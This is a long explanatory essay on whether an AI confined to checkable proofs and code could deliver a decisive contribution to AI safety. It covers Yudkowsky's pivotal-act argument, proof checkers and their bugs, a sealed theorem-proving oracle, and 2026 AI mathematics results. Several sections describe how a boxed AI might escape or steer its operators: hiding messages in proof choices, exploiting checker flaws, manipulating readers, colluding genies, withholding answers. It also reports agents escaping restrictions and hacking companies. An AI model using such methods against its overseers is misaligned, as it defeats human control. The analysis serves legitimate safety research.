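# Whether an AI confined to mathematics and code could make a decisive contribution to AI safety

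## The demand for a decisive act, and what a checkable output is

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Its hardest problem concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds human ability across the board and could do enormous harm if its goals were wrong. One proposal for getting useful work out of such a system without trusting it is to accept only work that a simple program can check. The standard example is a mathematical proof in a formal language. A computer can check each line and reject the proof if any line is wrong, regardless of who wrote it or why.

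Researchers disagree about how much an AI confined to mathematics and code could improve safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for decades that advanced AI threatens human survival, thinks that being useful is not enough. In his view, someone has to take a single step big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, and no AI output that humans can check beforehand will amount to such a step.

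This became a practical question in 2026. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. They completed the proof on November 20 and wrote it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes a mix of fascination and unease among mathematicians at results of this size. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how general-purpose AI agents escaped their restrictions inside OpenAI that May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. An AI that outputs only proofs looks attractive by comparison.

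Snider thinks it was lucky that AI systems surpassed humans at research before they had broad autonomy in the real world, because there may be time to use that ability on safety. A commenter replied that this depends on whether alignment has a solution. If robust alignment is far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is a leap in capability but brings alignment little closer.

### Yudkowsky's argument

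In 2022 Yudkowsky published a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and MIRI keeps a lightly revised edition, *AGI Ruin*. The argument relevant here begins with item 5. Yudkowsky grants that a developer can always build something too weak to do harm, as safe as a sponge, but a safe system at one company does not stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous one. He assumes that hardware and ideas spread so widely that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. He also assumes that agreements among the strongest players only delay this unless progress in both hardware and software halts everywhere.

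Item 6 is therefore the demand for a pivotal act, an action that greatly improves the outcome for the world, in particular by preventing others from building an unaligned AI that destroys it. (MIRI's edition has "pivotal use" in items 6 and 7 but keeps the older and more common "pivotal act" in item 30.) Alignment researchers apply the term strictly. Raising the odds of a good future from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing but would not count, because the same developers would still be racing each other afterwards. An advance that adds to a large pool, such as mathematical knowledge in general, usually does not count for the same reason.

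Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", meaning that an AI destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips on which developers train large models. He uses it to indicate how powerful an AI would have to be, since he estimates that burning the GPUs takes slightly more power than the least powerful act that would suffice. He does not advocate it, and he thinks that nanomachines hunting down chips through an open and complicated world would be needlessly hard to align. He chose it because people cannot respectably propose any pivotal act he knows of, but he can name this one and truthfully say he does not want it. Any scheme for aligning AI can then be judged by whether it would work on a system strong enough to burn the GPUs.

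According to item 7, a weaker machine could not suffice. A pivotal weak act is a pivotal act done with an AI that is passively safe, meaning that its limited ability makes it harmless whether or not its goals are right. The act must still prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It must also be something people cannot do today, or they would have no reason to wait for the AI.

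Yudkowsky holds that nothing meets all of these. The other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them, so success takes thinking that people cannot do for themselves. He says an AI that can do such thinking is never weak enough for its weakness to make it safe. He adds that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and found none. How much that failure shows depends on the search, and the one he had in mind ended before any AI could do mathematics beyond the human level.

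Item 30 extends the denial to outputs that people inspect before they use them. He argues that a pivotal act people cannot carry out today must rely on something the AI has worked out about the world and they have not, at minimum that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Without that knowledge, they cannot trace for themselves where the sequence leads. If they can trace all of it, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. Elsewhere in the list he compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out.

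His view had changed little by August 2026, when he debated the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. He has also considered a sealed machine that only proves stated theorems, and thought it might be safe but would certainly be useless. Other researchers, including Andrew Critch, reject the demand for a single act altogether. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch prefers many acts by many institutions.

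### How a program checks a proof

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. The idea behind it is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements that ends with the statement being proved. Each statement in the list is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B".

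Suppose the starting assumptions are P, "P implies Q" and "Q implies R", and somebody submits this list:

1. P
2. P implies Q
3. Q
4. Q implies R
5. R

The checker goes through the lines in order. It finds lines 1, 2 and 4 among the assumptions. For line 3 it searches for an earlier pair of lines of the right shape and finds lines 1 and 2. For line 5 it finds lines 3 and 4, so it accepts the list. Without line 2, it would have found no support for Q and rejected the list. The check doesn't depend on what P, Q and R mean. A competent programmer could write this checker in an afternoon and then read it through for mistakes.

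Real checkers have a richer logic but the same structure. In Lean, a one-word command proves that 1 + 1 = 2, and the same command fails on 1 ≠ 1. A program called the kernel does the final check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the software that searches for a proof adds nothing to what a user must trust, however complicated or unreliable it is, because it can only submit a candidate to the kernel.

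An untrusted author can supply a trustworthy proof because the author only has to find it, and others can check it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. The factors serve as a certificate, a piece of data that makes an answer quick to check, and the multiplication gives the same result whether the person who supplied them is honest or malicious. Mathematicians already rely on this when they work together. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura suggests that mathematicians most love being able to work with people they have never met.

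An attacker can still target the checker. Lean's developers treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious, because Lean code can run any command on the computer that builds it. For high-risk cases, they recommend that someone write the theorem statement in a safe environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine. Outside the sandbox, Lean's kernel replays the proof, and comparator checks that it proves the same statement. Even then, a user must trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and the person who wrote the statement.

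Together these make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. The kernel can have bugs. The July release notes of Lean (2026) record one, since fixed, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. For claims about software as it actually runs, the base also includes the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions, and models of the hardware and its surroundings.

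### Proving the wrong thing

The specification is the formal statement of what the AI is to prove, and humans must write or approve it. A checker cannot determine whether it expresses what they meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks the same but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This mistake does little damage, since no proof of a false statement will pass. The dangerous mistake is to write a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, and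 the proof will pass every check.

Long statements hide such slips. When an AI from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously enormous theorem, the definitions behind the statement ran to about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. The author observes that the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded. This is good evidence for a theorem mathematicians already believed, because a wrong definition would probably have made it unprovable, but it would be poor evidence for a new safety specification, where an untrusted AI might benefit from the mistake. Carelessness can also leave formal code that doesn't match the intended claim. Of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though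 OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation into Lean requires, is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the prose proof. Their theorem concerns the translation of whole texts. They treat separately the much easier task of finding a proof that Lean accepts when the theorem's statement is already correct in Lean. Using proofs from an untrusted AI requires only this easier task, as long as a human gets the statement right. The formal proof does not need to match any prose proof.

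### Confined by ability, confined by output

An "AI limited to mathematics" can be limited in ability or in output. An AI limited in ability can do only mathematics and code because it never learned anything else. The nearest precedent is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which surpassed human knowledge of Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. An AI limited in output may have general ability, but its operators release only work that passes a mechanical check.

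The strong provers of 2026 are general systems, so people can confine only their output. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported in March that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a C compression library, to Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Claude is just as general, and Snider praises it as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. That praise is about Claude's good behavior, which a proof checker is meant to spare people from relying on.

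In terms of this distinction, Yudkowsky's items 7 and 8 concern ability. In item 7, he argues that a passively safe AI is safe because it is weak. In item 8, he argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. By that reasoning, an AI that excels at mathematics and code would have gained many other abilities too, though it is unsettled whether this holds for a system trained only on formal proofs. In item 10, he seems to accept that an AI that doesn't know how its own code and training came about would find it harder to escape than one that has read terabytes of internet text. Training on human-written code would reduce that ignorance, because programs contain a lot of information about the people who wrote them.

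Item 30 concerns output, as does his warning that a much smarter AI could probably escape just by producing things that humans look at. An AI confined by limits on its output is not passively safe, because its harmlessness depends on the barrier around it, and a thief who copied the model would have it without the barrier.

### Checking without understanding

In item 30 Yudkowsky imagines people who check a plan by understanding it. A proof checker can verify a proof that neither it nor its user understands. People can therefore learn from a checked proof a fact that they could not have discovered and cannot explain. If a fact has a formal proof, "the AI knows something we do not" does not imply "we cannot check it."

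Some mathematicians dislike accepting a result because a machine has checked it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself by studying the argument. This is a serious complaint about mathematics, but it matters less for safety. An engineer who needs to know that a program cannot leak a password can do without understanding why.

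Much of item 30 still holds, though. Checking a proof establishes that a theorem is true, but Yudkowsky worries about what happens when people act on it in a world that nobody fully knows. Multiplying the factors of a bank's encryption key would confirm that they are correct, but publishing them could be a disaster. A proof covers only the consequences that its specification describes. To prove that an act is safe, somebody must first formally describe the part of the world it affects, and it is far from obvious that this can be done for any pivotal act.

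A proposed counterexample to Yudkowsky therefore has to face four questions.

1. Can a program check the output mechanically? If the check needs human judgment at some point, item 30 applies there in full.
2. What must humans supply? At a minimum they supply the specification, and for anything physical they also need a description of the surroundings that is accurate enough to rely on. An AI that writes these itself has moved the trust problem without solving it.
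3. Could people do it without the AI? If they could, the AI adds speed or lowers the cost. That can matter a great deal, but then someone should explain why people have not done it already.
4. Would it stop a careless developer a year later, or make that developer harmless? Preventing the dangerous system is one way to pass. Defenses that the system cannot get through would serve equally well, provided they cover every route it might take.

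## A machine that only proves stated theorems

The sealed machine that Yudkowsky considered safe but useless comes from *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is the standard list of axioms from which mathematicians derive almost everything else. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions.

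*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) explains why oracle AI attracted safety researchers. An oracle can affect the world only through the person who reads its answers, so it might help people design safer systems before anyone knows how to give an AI the right goals. However, a very capable oracle could work out what each reader wants, offer it, and argue that granting it more power is the right thing to do. Researchers have proposed keeping the oracle physically sealed, allowing only yes/no answers, running it in a simulated world, or resetting it after each question so that it cannot build on earlier answers.

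### From a sealed chamber to a single bit

In the Arbital dialogue, Alice wants to build a safe AI and Bob looks for ways it could go wrong. She starts with an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is safe only if the AI really has no other goal, which is difficult to formalize. He adds that a "genie", an AI that acts in the world and builds its own nanotechnology, could protect people from other AIs, so an oracle that was only 0.01% safer would not be worth the lost power.

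Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the flow of electrons in the computer's transistors, and a much smarter system might exploit that. So Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware, which should keep it from learning how its computations affect the waves. But someone on Earth still reads the answers, and the AI can manipulate that person, so Alice decides not to tell it about humans. Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code.

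She then limits the answer to a few bits, too few for a persuasive speech. The AI could still send a signal by choosing when to reply, so she fixes the time of the reply too.

By now the machine can leak almost no information, and Bob asks what anyone could do with so little. Alice would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. One bit is enough to reply, but nobody can check the answer. An AI with bad goals would name whichever policy suited it, or suited a hostile AI that someone might build later. Alice doubts that it could cooperate with a machine that does not exist yet, but Bob insists that it could.

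Her last restriction makes the bit checkable. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI submits a proof in ZF to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and no human reads the proof. If the verifier works correctly, the AI cannot get a 1 for a false theorem, whatever its goals are. It can only decide whether to submit a proof. Bob agrees that this complete system might work.

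The verifier must work correctly, and the AI has a strong incentive to look for flaws like the kernel bug in Lean. Sarma and Hay have a similar worry about computer algebra systems, programs such as Mathematica that calculate answers without proving them. They propose joining these systems to theorem provers because a larger AI could exploit flaws in them to mislead its users.

Bob concedes that the machine is safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking it whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the machine could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob sees this as one more contribution to a large pool. He adds that in MIRI's research, people almost never have an exact theorem in mind and lack only the proof. He estimates that the machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but his own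 only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is in thinking up the theorems.

Alice proposes letting the machine suggest theorems, such as ones about the form of a "tiling agent", an AI design that can build successors and still trust them. Bob objects that this would again give the AI a rich output channel, and that it could hide a trick in the suggested design that lets it take over later.

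Arbital advises anyone who proposes a restricted AI to spell out how it will save the world, because the details often show that the plan is unsafe or useless. This is good advice, but Bob's argument that the machine would be useless is weaker than his argument that it would be safe. The safety argument covers everything the machine can output, while the uselessness argument rests on one institute's experience with one kind of research. A single theorem with large enough practical consequences would refute it. Whether alignment theory now has theorems ready to be proved is a separate question.

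### What Yudkowsky told Ngo

In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed mathematical AI with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. Yudkowsky said that if an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, that "would immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He added that humanity would still be in danger, and that he would not know how to build the AI without killing everybody. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects the main passages of the discussion.

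He imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers that he took to be only mildly out of human reach. People could then try to build what he called a shallow mind, which would play against itself, memorize an enormous number of fairly simple patterns in proofs, and combine them through deep search. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its memory and search might be enough for this one job. He wasn't sure that it would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

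Such a prover might also lack goals in the ordinary sense. Human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove one statement in order to reach another. Yudkowsky thought that a search like AlphaZero's could supply this direction from outside the neural network, and that the search might be powerful enough without being able to reason about itself. Such a system could be superhuman at formal proof without making plans about the world.

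He cautioned that people underestimate how much proving theorems has in common with other abilities. Humans prove theorems with the same mental equipment they use to chip stone handaxes and deal with one another. He argued that someone who understood what these tasks share would find it more plausible that a good enough prover could learn to make tools and manipulate people.

The strong provers of 2026 are general systems, which fits the caveat. This doesn't show that a shallow prover is impossible, since the general route may just have been easier. The Arbital machine doesn't need a shallow prover. Its safety comes from restricting what the AI can output, and Bob assumes that the AI inside may be hostile and far smarter than its operators.

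### A choice among correct answers

One bit about a theorem is very little information. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, Simon Fischer tries to get more out of the sealed machine without letting its AI influence anyone. He wants to show that people could perform a pivotal act with an AI whose goals are wrong.

A yes/no question belongs to the class computer scientists call NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some certificate lets a computer confirm it quickly. "Does this theorem have a proof of at most a million symbols?" is such a question, and the proof is the certificate. "Does this program have an input that makes it crash?" is another. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson invited readers to imagine a genie that answers such questions. One reader, Ernest Davis, proposed asking it for proofs of less than 500 pages. Aaronson's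 own list of requests includes the location of the remains of Malaysia Flight 370, which a search ship could confirm but a proof checker could not.

Releasing a certificate can be dangerous even after the verifier has approved it. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter that passes only valid proofs. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more power.

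This opening can carry up to log₂(m) bits of information, where m is the number of certificates that would pass the check, because k yes/no signals can tell 2ᵏ cases apart. An author who could arrange a proof in 1,024 equally valid ways could therefore hide ten bits in the arrangement. Real proofs allow far more variation, since an author can rename variables, reorder lemmas and add unnecessary steps. If exactly one certificate would pass, the capacity is log₂(1) = 0 bits, and the AI has no say in what comes out. Christiano made the same distinction in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), which also proposed a stronger box than Alice's chamber on the Moon. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to run a program in encrypted form, so that nobody without the key can tell its computations from those of a harmless program. An AI running this way could not send a readable signal through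 its radio waves, provided that the encryption is sound and the key stays out of its reach.

People can make the answer unique by asking for it one piece at a time. Take a toy problem in which the valid certificates are the three-bit strings with exactly two 1s, which are 011, 101 and 110. An AI that hands one over has a choice of three, worth about 1.6 bits. Suppose that people ask these questions instead, and see only the verifier's replies:

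1. Does any valid string begin with 0? The AI shows the verifier 011, and the reply is yes.
2. Does any valid string begin with 00? The reply is no, so the second bit must be 1.
3. Is 010 valid? The reply is no, so the last bit must be 1.

The questions lead to 011, the first valid string in numerical order, which was already the right answer before the AI did anything. For a real problem, people would first ask for the length of the shortest certificate and then find its bits in the same way. Christiano notes that a cleverer procedure needs far fewer questions. One series of guesses narrows down the length, and another adds random constraints until a single solution remains. With this procedure, about 80 questions would be enough to extract a proof a trillion symbols long.

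The weakness is that the verifier can confirm a yes by checking a certificate, but a no means only that no certificate arrived. If the AI withholds 011 at question 1, people conclude that the string must begin with 1, ask about 10, and end up with 101. If it also withholds 101 when they ask about 10, they end up with 110. The AI can therefore still choose among all three strings by withholding certificates.

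### Proving that no answer exists

Fischer's remedy is to require proof for a "no" answer too, using interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier that can do only modest calculations questions a powerful but untrusted prover, which can't predict the questions. For example, a person who sees colors can convince a colorblind friend that two balls differ in color. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who saw no difference would have to guess, and would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.

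The same idea works for the toy problem. Suppose the AI wants to convince the verifier, falsely, that no valid string begins with 0. If the other two bits are y and z, the string 0yz is valid exactly when y × z = 1. The number of valid strings that begin with 0 is therefore the sum of y × z over the four possible pairs, 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. To do so, the AI has to claim that this sum is 0.

In a realistic problem, the verifier could not add up all the terms, so it lets the AI do most of the work and checks that work as follows.

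1. The verifier asks for the formula that remains after adding the terms for z = 0 and z = 1. The true formula is y, and its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 1. The AI needs a total of 0, so it has to send a false formula, say the constant 0.
2. The verifier now treats y as an ordinary number and picks a value at random, say 10. The AI's formula gives 0 there and the true one gives 10, so the AI must defend another false claim, that 10 × z adds up to 0 over z = 0 and z = 1.
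3. The verifier asks for the formula in z. The true one is 10 × z, and the AI again sends the constant 0.
4. The verifier picks z = 7 at random. It can do the remaining calculation alone, and finds that 10 × 7 is 70 and not 0. It rejects the claim.

The true and false formulas are all straight lines, and two different straight lines cross at most once. A cheating AI goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. If the verifier draws from a billion numbers, the chance of this happening in either of the two rounds is at most two in a billion. An honest AI with a true claim, such as the claim that no valid string begins with 00, passes every time.

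Interactive proofs can settle much more than counts of short strings. IP is the class of problems that a fast verifier can settle by exchanging a limited number of messages with a prover, using random choices that the prover cannot see. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. In both definitions, "limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The two classes are provably equal (IP = PSPACE). PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games generalized to boards of any size, where a winning strategy must answer every possible line of play and nobody knows a short certificate. To recover certificates, Fischer needs only a small part of this power, which is the ability to prove that no certificate with a given beginning exists.

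In the method above, an honest AI must add up a term for every possible certificate, and with 300 free bits there are more terms than atoms in the observable universe. A clever AI might find shortcuts for particular problems, or an ordinary formal proof that no certificate exists. Fischer acknowledges that he does not know how much extra work the prover would face, and that this work might make the approach useless or put a careful team at a disadvantage against its rivals.

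### Silence as a way to steer

Even if the AI must prove every yes and every no, it can still refuse to give a proof. In the three-question example, it could stop at question 1, 2 or 3, or finish, and those four outcomes can convey two bits of information. Operators can reduce this to one bit by having a program ask all the questions inside the box and release either the whole string or nothing. They cannot reduce it to zero, because they can't distinguish an AI that refuses from one that cannot solve the problem.

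If people choose each problem in light of the last result, an AI that controls one bit per problem could in principle choose among about a billion research paths over thirty problems. It might withhold answers that lead toward a safe design and supply ones that lead toward a dangerous design, even though every answer it gave would be correct. Fischer calls this "a potentially fatal obstacle" and offers two partial remedies.

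One remedy for an AI that withholds proofs is to choose which AIs to run. If operators suspect that an AI is holding back, they can replace it, modify it, or compare several AIs on problems of varying difficulty. This works only as far as they can predict a problem's difficulty, which they often can't do for problems no human has solved. The other remedy is to write down in advance which question will follow each possible result, so that the AI's silence has only consequences that people have already considered. But Fischer worries that a team may be unable to write a plan that leads all the way to a pivotal act, and that without one, committing to the questions in advance could cripple the project. For the timing of answers, he suggests a simpler fix of waiting a set period and treating any later answer as a refusal.

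Christiano had tried to stop the genie from withholding proofs by giving it a reason to supply them. In his story, the genie cares most about its own survival. Its owner calls up a new genie for each question, frees it if it supplies a proof, and destroys it if it does not. Christiano later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to the objections in the comments. One commenter argued that genies in separate bottles could cooperate without communicating, since each could predict how the others would reason in the same position. They could all withhold short, harmless proofs until a question allowed a longer proof with a hidden message. Christiano had answered that a genie facing destruction would gain nothing by this, and other commenters doubted that anyone could guarantee a genie that cared most about its own survival.

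The harm an AI can do by withholding an answer depends on the plan. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pessimistically assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually lead to the AI's escape. One of its designs therefore lets the AI choose only from a short list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. An operator who asks a single yes/no question can vet "no answer" in the same way. In Yudkowsky's story about the aliens, an AI that refuses to prove the conjecture leaves everyone's situation unchanged. Refusal becomes a serious danger in a long research program where each result shapes the next question, and Fischer's more ambitious uses involve programs like this.

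### Molecular machines from a formal specification

Fischer sorts the possible uses of his oracle by whether they are feasible and whether they would be pivotal. He thinks it could clearly prove theorems, design software and break codes, but that none of these is a pivotal act in itself. It could probably design more capable AI, which would not be pivotal either. He is unsure whether it could find AI designs that people can understand, or whether those would be enough. The only candidate he thinks would clearly be pivotal if it worked is nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule that could, for example, destroy the world's GPUs.

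Fischer argues that because chemistry obeys mathematical laws, people might be able to write a mathematical specification of a molecular machine and of a process for making it. They would then ask the oracle for a design that meets the specification and recover the design bit by bit. A commenter objected that a single 1 from the box would show only that a design exists, and Fischer replied that the interactive version can extract the whole design. That version can also handle problems in PSPACE, which helps because a computer can simulate a quantum system of moderate size in limited memory, although the simulation may take an astronomically long time.

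This answers part of Yudkowsky's item 30. People could obtain a design they could never have invented, and the AI would not have chosen which of the many valid designs they got. If stating what a machine must do is much easier than finding one that does it, the AI makes an enormous contribution through a channel that gives it almost no influence.

The difficulty is in writing the specification, though Fischer says he is not qualified to judge how hard this would be. The people writing it would first need a world model of the physics, accurate enough for a machine of many thousands of atoms and simple enough for a verifier to use. They would then have to describe the machine's surroundings, which for one that hunts for GPUs include weather, dust, living cells and people who want to stop it. Finally, they would have to state its purpose. A machine that destroys everything within a kilometer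 satisfies "disables every GPU within a kilometer", just as a program that returns an empty list satisfies a careless specification for sorting. To rule that out, they would have to define harm to people and property in formal terms, and to keep the machine from spreading, they would have to limit what its copies do. Humans would therefore face much of what makes alignment hard.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues more generally that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* illustrates the problem. Its twenty proposals include a program whose effects are limited in space and time, such as a tiny robot that turns a certain amount of matter into diamond and then stops. Its author assumes that the oracle itself converts loosely worded problems into formal ones, which would let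 an untrusted AI decide what it has to prove. Commenters replied that most of the twenty are not easy to state formally, and one noted that people had worked for years on a formal specification of the diamond problem. The author defended the list as a reply to the claim that provers would not help at all, and guessed that two or three of the uses were practical with systems built before superintelligence.

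Making the answer unique prevents the AI from picking the worst design that fits the specification, but the resulting design may still be terrible. Christiano gave the example of cancer cures. If almost all of them also wiped out humanity, an impartially chosen cure would almost certainly do so too. A search through an immense space of designs may also find machines that meet the specification only because the physical model is slightly wrong.

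Somebody then has to build the machine, using either instruments that exist today or better ones that can be made from them through a proven sequence of steps. Each step depends on real materials behaving as the model predicts. Testing a prototype in a sealed laboratory would catch many mistakes. It might be possible to specify a machine that survives only in such a laboratory at a fixed temperature, but that machine could not destroy GPUs elsewhere. For a machine to be pivotal, its builders have to release it into surroundings for which nobody has a complete formal description.

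The AI's part in this plan is limited to mathematics, since it supplies only a string that passes a formal check. The act itself goes beyond mathematics because people must write down the physics and the machine's purpose, build the machine and release it.

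## What AI mathematics delivered in 2026

Nobody has built Alice's sealed machine, but in 2026 AI systems did much of what she wanted from it, including proving the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem she proposed to ask it about. The year is therefore a test of Bob's doubt that such progress would help save the world from AI. It is only a partial test because mathematicians worked with these systems for months and read what they wrote, whereas Alice would have let only a single bit out of the machine.

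### Six months of theorems

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem about points in the plane. OpenAI followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at the company's public prices. The same month, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it improved a longstanding result about how many zeros of the zeta function lie where Riemann conjectured (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026).

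In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its agents took about 88 hours to find a case where this happens, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems with AI help, and Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work.

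On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Roughly one problem in eleven therefore yielded a result. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By Xena's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the sort of error a proof checker catches. One shared error is weak evidence of how many more there are in the papers without Lean code.

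Three weeks later OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of n variables to meet a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any method. A method that took 2 to the power √n steps, for example, would have refuted it. With 10,000 variables, that method would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

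A day later, Anthropic published a second refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the discovery to an internal research version of Claude. The o(n) in the title is a quantity that becomes negligible next to n as n grows. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. The repository hosting Anthropic's paper labels the paper's text as mostly AI-generated and lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

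OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The result is half of another Millennium Prize Problem, and the other half, a claim about the smallest mass the theory allows, was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, reporting for the committee, objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof.

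Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Most of OpenAI's October results had come from a single prompt, but Alpöge guided Claude for months (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). By his own account, he began in an easier area of mathematics, then directed the search to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. Alpöge's code also proves a more general theorem about a whole family of functions like Riemann's, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He published no paper, but the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

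### How to audit a proof that nobody has read

"Checked in Lean" means that Lean accepted some proof of some formal statement. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, published four tests that AI-written Lean code should pass before anyone relies on it. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of reviewed mathematics, then applied all four tests to Alpöge's code and published the results within a day as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

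Buzzard's first test is whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal version says that for every natural number n there is a natural number p such that p is greater than n **and** both p and p + 2 are prime. Changing one symbol in Lean gives a different statement, that for every n there is a p such that **if** p is greater than n, then both p and p + 2 are prime. This is easy to prove with p = 0, which is never greater than n, so the condition never applies and the "if" sentence is true. Lean will rightly accept the proof, although it has nothing to do with twin primes.

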